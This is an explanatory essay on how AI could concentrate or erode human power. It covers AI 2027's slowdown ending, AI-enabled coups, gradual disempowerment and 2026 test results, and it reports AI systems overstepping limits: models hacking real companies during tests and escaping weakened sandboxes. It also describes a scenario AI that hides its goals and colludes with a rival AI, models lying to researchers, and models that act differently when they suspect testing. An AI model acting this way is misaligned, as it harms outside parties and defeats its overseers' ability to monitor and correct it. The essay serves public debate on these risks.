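Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, tried to work out month by month what might really happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In one ending, a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. The other, the "slowdown" ending, is the authors' best guess at how people might muddle through:

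1. In late 2027, amid public alarm about OpenBrain's newest model, a committee overseeing the company votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers question isolated copies of the model, catch them telling contradictory lies and shut it down.
2. They build a weaker model that reasons in readable English. It still has the wrong goals at first but can't hide them, and after many attempts the researchers find a training method that gives its successor the right ones.
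3. The president shuts down the AI projects of five trailing American companies and has most of their computers sold to OpenBrain, which then has half of the world's AI computing power. A committee of five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president, controls the AI's basic instructions.
4. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, and the human researchers can no longer keep up with it.
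5. The American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace treaty, and both countries start switching to chips that can run only AIs that obey it.
6. By 2029 robots are common, and basic incomes and foreign aid are ending poverty even in developing countries.

OpenBrain's AI does what its makers intend, and everyone has enough. But hardly anyone outside the committee has any control over it. The public version has undisclosed instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. The adviser on everyone's phone tries to answer honestly, "except on certain topics". When voters ask who controls the AIs, the vice president talks vaguely about a group of experts. The 2028 election is mostly fair, but only because enough committee members want it to be.

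Kokotajlo and colleagues don't think this could last. Eventually the public would demand the power back, and the committee would have to hand it over or use the AI to end democracy. They find both outcomes plausible. Some members might want to share power, and a divided committee couldn't turn the AI against Congress. Others might fear that superintelligent investigators would uncover their past crimes, and the AI could offer them a plan to end democracy with almost no risk of failure.

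People outside the United States have even less say. The AIs help organise a bloodless coup in China, and elections follow. Countries then join a world government that resembles the Federation and carries United Nations branding, but the United States controls it.

DeepCent's AI in AI 2027 is a useful reply to Banks. It secretly cares nothing for China, wants to do interesting research forever, and sees the Chinese population as an annoying obstacle. A mind like that is easy to imagine, so we can't rely on a curious AI to be kind.

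### How the authors changed their forecast

In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note to the web version of *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been the team's single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. Programming counts as fully automated when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software.

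In its next update, the AI Futures Project judged that AI was advancing at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. It counted two predictions as successes: the one about AI coding in early 2026, and the one that Chinese models would be about six months behind (it now puts the gap at about seven). It graded the mid-2026 chapter as more of a miss. In the scenario, the Chinese government starts merging the country's AI projects then, a process that takes about a year, but the forecasters had seen no sign of this. These checks cover only the part of the story before AI becomes superhuman, so they can't show whether researchers could repair a deceptive model in a few months, or whether a committee with that much power would allow a fair election.

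The AI Futures Project never recommended *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, which it says rests on optimistic assumptions about alignment. In July 2026 it published a plan it does recommend, *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

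Life would still change very fast under the plan. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that only 8 per cent of Americans would still have paid work by the mid-2030s, and that the average person would become about 200 times as rich during the decade, partly through a "Citizen's Dividend". The plan depends on a deal that each side can verify and on keeping the process reversible.

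A reader commenting on the announcement objected that the plan leaves out the obvious possibility of the American government taking over the AI companies. Voters who dislike the companies might well support that, and it would return control to a few people. The president does something similar in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

Even this plan may end with machines in charge. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040*, a commenter who appears to be a co-author wrote that by the end people should mostly be handing problems over to the AIs, and conceded that making AIs wise enough for this may be very difficult. This arrangement is close to the Culture's. People would have the extra decade to check that the machines would treat them well before it became impossible to overrule them.

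### Machines that obey one person

An AI that does exactly what it is told is dangerous if the wrong person gives the orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this need. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but their coup collapsed within three days. The troops never stormed the parliament building, whereas robot soldiers loyal to the plotters would have.

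This could happen in several ways. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person. Someone inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, so that systems in the army and the ministries obeyed one person. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan, persuade and develop weapons faster than anyone else could respond.

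Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check it for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most capable systems. The committee in *AI 2027* takes one such precaution by letting every member read the others' conversations with the AI. This protects the members from one another, but the committee as a whole could still use the AI against the public.

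Training machines to refuse some orders is risky. A robot soldier that won't fire on a crowd is behaving well, but a system that decides for itself which orders are legitimate might also refuse a lawful order to shut down. The safest approach is probably a narrow rule that machines refuse to help anyone take power by force but never resist being switched off. Someone plotting a coup could exploit this rule by switching off the army's robots, but couldn't then use those robots to storm a parliament.

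### When nobody seizes power

People could also lose control without a coup, even if every AI system did what its user asked. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. People visibly steer these institutions by voting and shopping. The need for human work and thought also affects how the institutions behave, but this is hard to notice because no society has ever been without that need.

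Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of US output, so companies mostly make things that people want. Suppose an economy produces 100 and households spend 70. Automation then raises output to 1,000, and households living on dividends and benefits spend 100. They are better off, but their share of spending has fallen from 70 per cent to 10. Most of the remaining spending might be automated businesses buying from one another, and companies would pay more attention to those customers. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet even their basic needs, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials.

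This could happen even if no company wanted it. If one firm lets AI choose its suppliers in seconds while a competitor's managers check every order, the competitor may lose business until it stops checking. Employers also have to pay taxes and follow safety rules for human staff, but few such requirements apply to AI. If students expect machines to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, which gives employers another reason to automate it.

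The argument about culture starts from the fact that ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a cult that ruins its members' lives eventually runs short of members. If AI systems wrote, recommended and increasingly read most of what circulated, a harmful idea could survive even if it ruined the people who held it. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot slipped into a moody and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, and the posts became training data for later models. A few lines of text could then make other companies' models behave like Sydney. Sydney did little harm, but it may be an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads partly because AI systems can easily copy it.

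Many people might also come to prefer AI friends, therapists and partners because they have unlimited patience. This could be pleasant, but people who got their news, advice and affection from AI would be less able to notice where it was leading them.

Governments might stop depending on taxpayers and soldiers, as rentier states partly have. Elections could continue while politicians asked AI which laws to pass and how to write them. If the laws became too complicated to understand without AI, there might be no official who could explain a decision to a citizen who complained about it. Protest would also be harder, because automated surveillance could identify the organisers before anyone gathered.

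Each change would speed up the others. A company that automates can spend its profits on lobbying for looser rules and on advertising that makes AI seem normal, as tobacco companies did for cigarettes. Looser rules allow more automation, which brings more profit. A government afraid of falling behind other countries may not need much persuading, and citizens who spend their days talking to AI may not object.

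Kulveit and colleagues warn that remedies for gradual disempowerment can make it worse. If a government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people depend less on employers but more on the government. The state gains economic power over its citizens while they lose their economic power over it. A public wealth fund could have this effect even if it paid generously. Similarly, a government that protects people from AI propaganda gains more power over what they read.

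In each of these cases, the machines could mostly do what their users asked, but people would keep very different amounts of control:

| | Does the AI do what its makers intend? | Whose intentions count? | Can the public correct or replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Culture | Yes, the Minds are benevolent | Everyone's, including the machines' | Probably only if other Minds agree |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Yes in the US, no in China | Those of 10 to 20 committee members | Only if the committee gives up power |
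| AI-enabled coup | Yes | Those of the people who seize power | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | Often, task by task | Nobody's in particular | Less and less |

### What tests of real models found in 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026), the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but found no attempt to conceal it.

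Other companies had the same problem. CNN reported a break-in by one of Meta's models in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

People made the first mistake in the Anthropic tests, but that doesn't excuse the models. We would expect a locksmith hired to practise on an empty house to stop if he found a family asleep upstairs. An AI that carries on because its instructions say the house is empty is obedient in one sense, but it isn't doing what its makers want.

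In November Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic weakened the barriers around its models. Mythos 5.2 used something outside those barriers in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5.

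This is a large improvement. The test was designed to give models an opportunity to misbehave, so 3.1 per cent isn't the rate to expect in ordinary use. But even a much lower rate could matter in a society that relied on AI for everything. If a country's AI systems had a million chances a day to overstep their limits and took one in ten thousand, they would do so 100 times a day.

The result is also hard to interpret because the model often suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

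A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better than usual. It may behave just as well at other times, but testers can't tell that from the test. The break-ins point to the opposite danger, since a model that thinks nothing around it is real may be more reckless than usual. Testers need to know how a model behaves when it believes its actions have real effects, and that is becoming harder to find out.

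### The case for optimism

Optimists can cite the same test results. The fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent suggests that developers can find a bad behaviour and train most of it away. The models in the four Anthropic incidents also didn't try to hide what they had done, which made the problem easier to study. Today's models look more like careless assistants than like DeepCent's scheming AI. It is reasonable to expect further progress, but researchers can still check much of what these models do, and they would find that far harder with a superintelligence.

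Many competing systems may also help, because one company's AI could check another's and no single owner would control them all. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on suitable computers, are only months behind the best commercial ones. *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, credits open-weight models with preventing concentrations of power but says they require strong defences against misuse.

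Competition protects people less if the leader can pull away. The weaker model that OpenBrain builds in the slowdown ending makes AI research about 20 times as fast. At that speed, a company with a seven-month lead could use those months to make progress that would previously have taken nearly twelve years. Its rivals would also need enough computers to run whatever they copied or invented. Competing AIs might also cooperate against people. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese AI secretly offers to betray its government in return for a share of the resources in space, and the American AI accepts.

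AI could also make citizens stronger. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect that cheap AI would by default help people investigate who really runs their country, so a committee that wanted to hide its power would have to restrict access to honest AI. Voters can therefore treat it as a warning sign if a government keeps the best models for itself or forbids public models to discuss who controls them, because public access to honest AI is one of the main reasons for optimism.

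### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat society as almost passive. They include plenty of feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it. But people organise, strike, vote and change their minds, often in response to what they expect a technology to do. If enough customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of superintelligence could likewise transform politics before superintelligence exists, a break Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

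Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Recent American politics supports this. Most people in one survey wanted to make AI companies give half their stock to the public, and strong AI legislation became more likely after the November elections. Even in *AI 2027*, public pressure helps bring about the slowdown.

The criticism is partly unfair to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which does address why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic, cultural and political pressures would weaken people's ability to resist. They also propose countermeasures, such as tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, but say nobody has a convincing plan.

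Their answer is more persuasive about a late stage than an early one. While companies still need staff and governments still need soldiers, an angry public can get laws passed. Once machines have replaced both, people may be just as angry but have much less influence. Conflict could also make things worse, since a government that took over the AI companies during a crisis might keep them. Jedlička's objection undermines the idea that people would lose control gradually and without resisting, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

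Good advice to each user can still produce a bad result for all of them. This weakens another objection, that if every AI did what its user wanted, it would warn people before they drifted into a future nobody wanted. For example, two supermarket chains might both prefer to keep human managers, yet each chain's AI could correctly advise replacing them before the other chain does. AI could help write and monitor a rule that bound both chains, but somebody with authority over both would have to want the rule.

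Alternatively, the people who owned the machines might stay in control. If an AI manager spent a company's money on its own projects, the shareholders could replace it, provided it obeyed them. This is a good reason to doubt that full automation must hand power to the machines. But people without shares could lose their influence either way.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that gradual disempowerment would be permanent and might end in human extinction. For it to be permanent, people would have to lose every means of correction and never regain one, despite having many chances to act. The strongest part is the more modest claim that competition gives companies and governments reasons to hand decisions to AI, and that making each system obey its user doesn't remove those reasons.

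Governments could check how far this has gone by, for example, running a tax office on a different company's AI for one week a year, with human staff deciding the disputed cases. If the office couldn't manage the switch, the public would already have lost some of its power to replace the machines.
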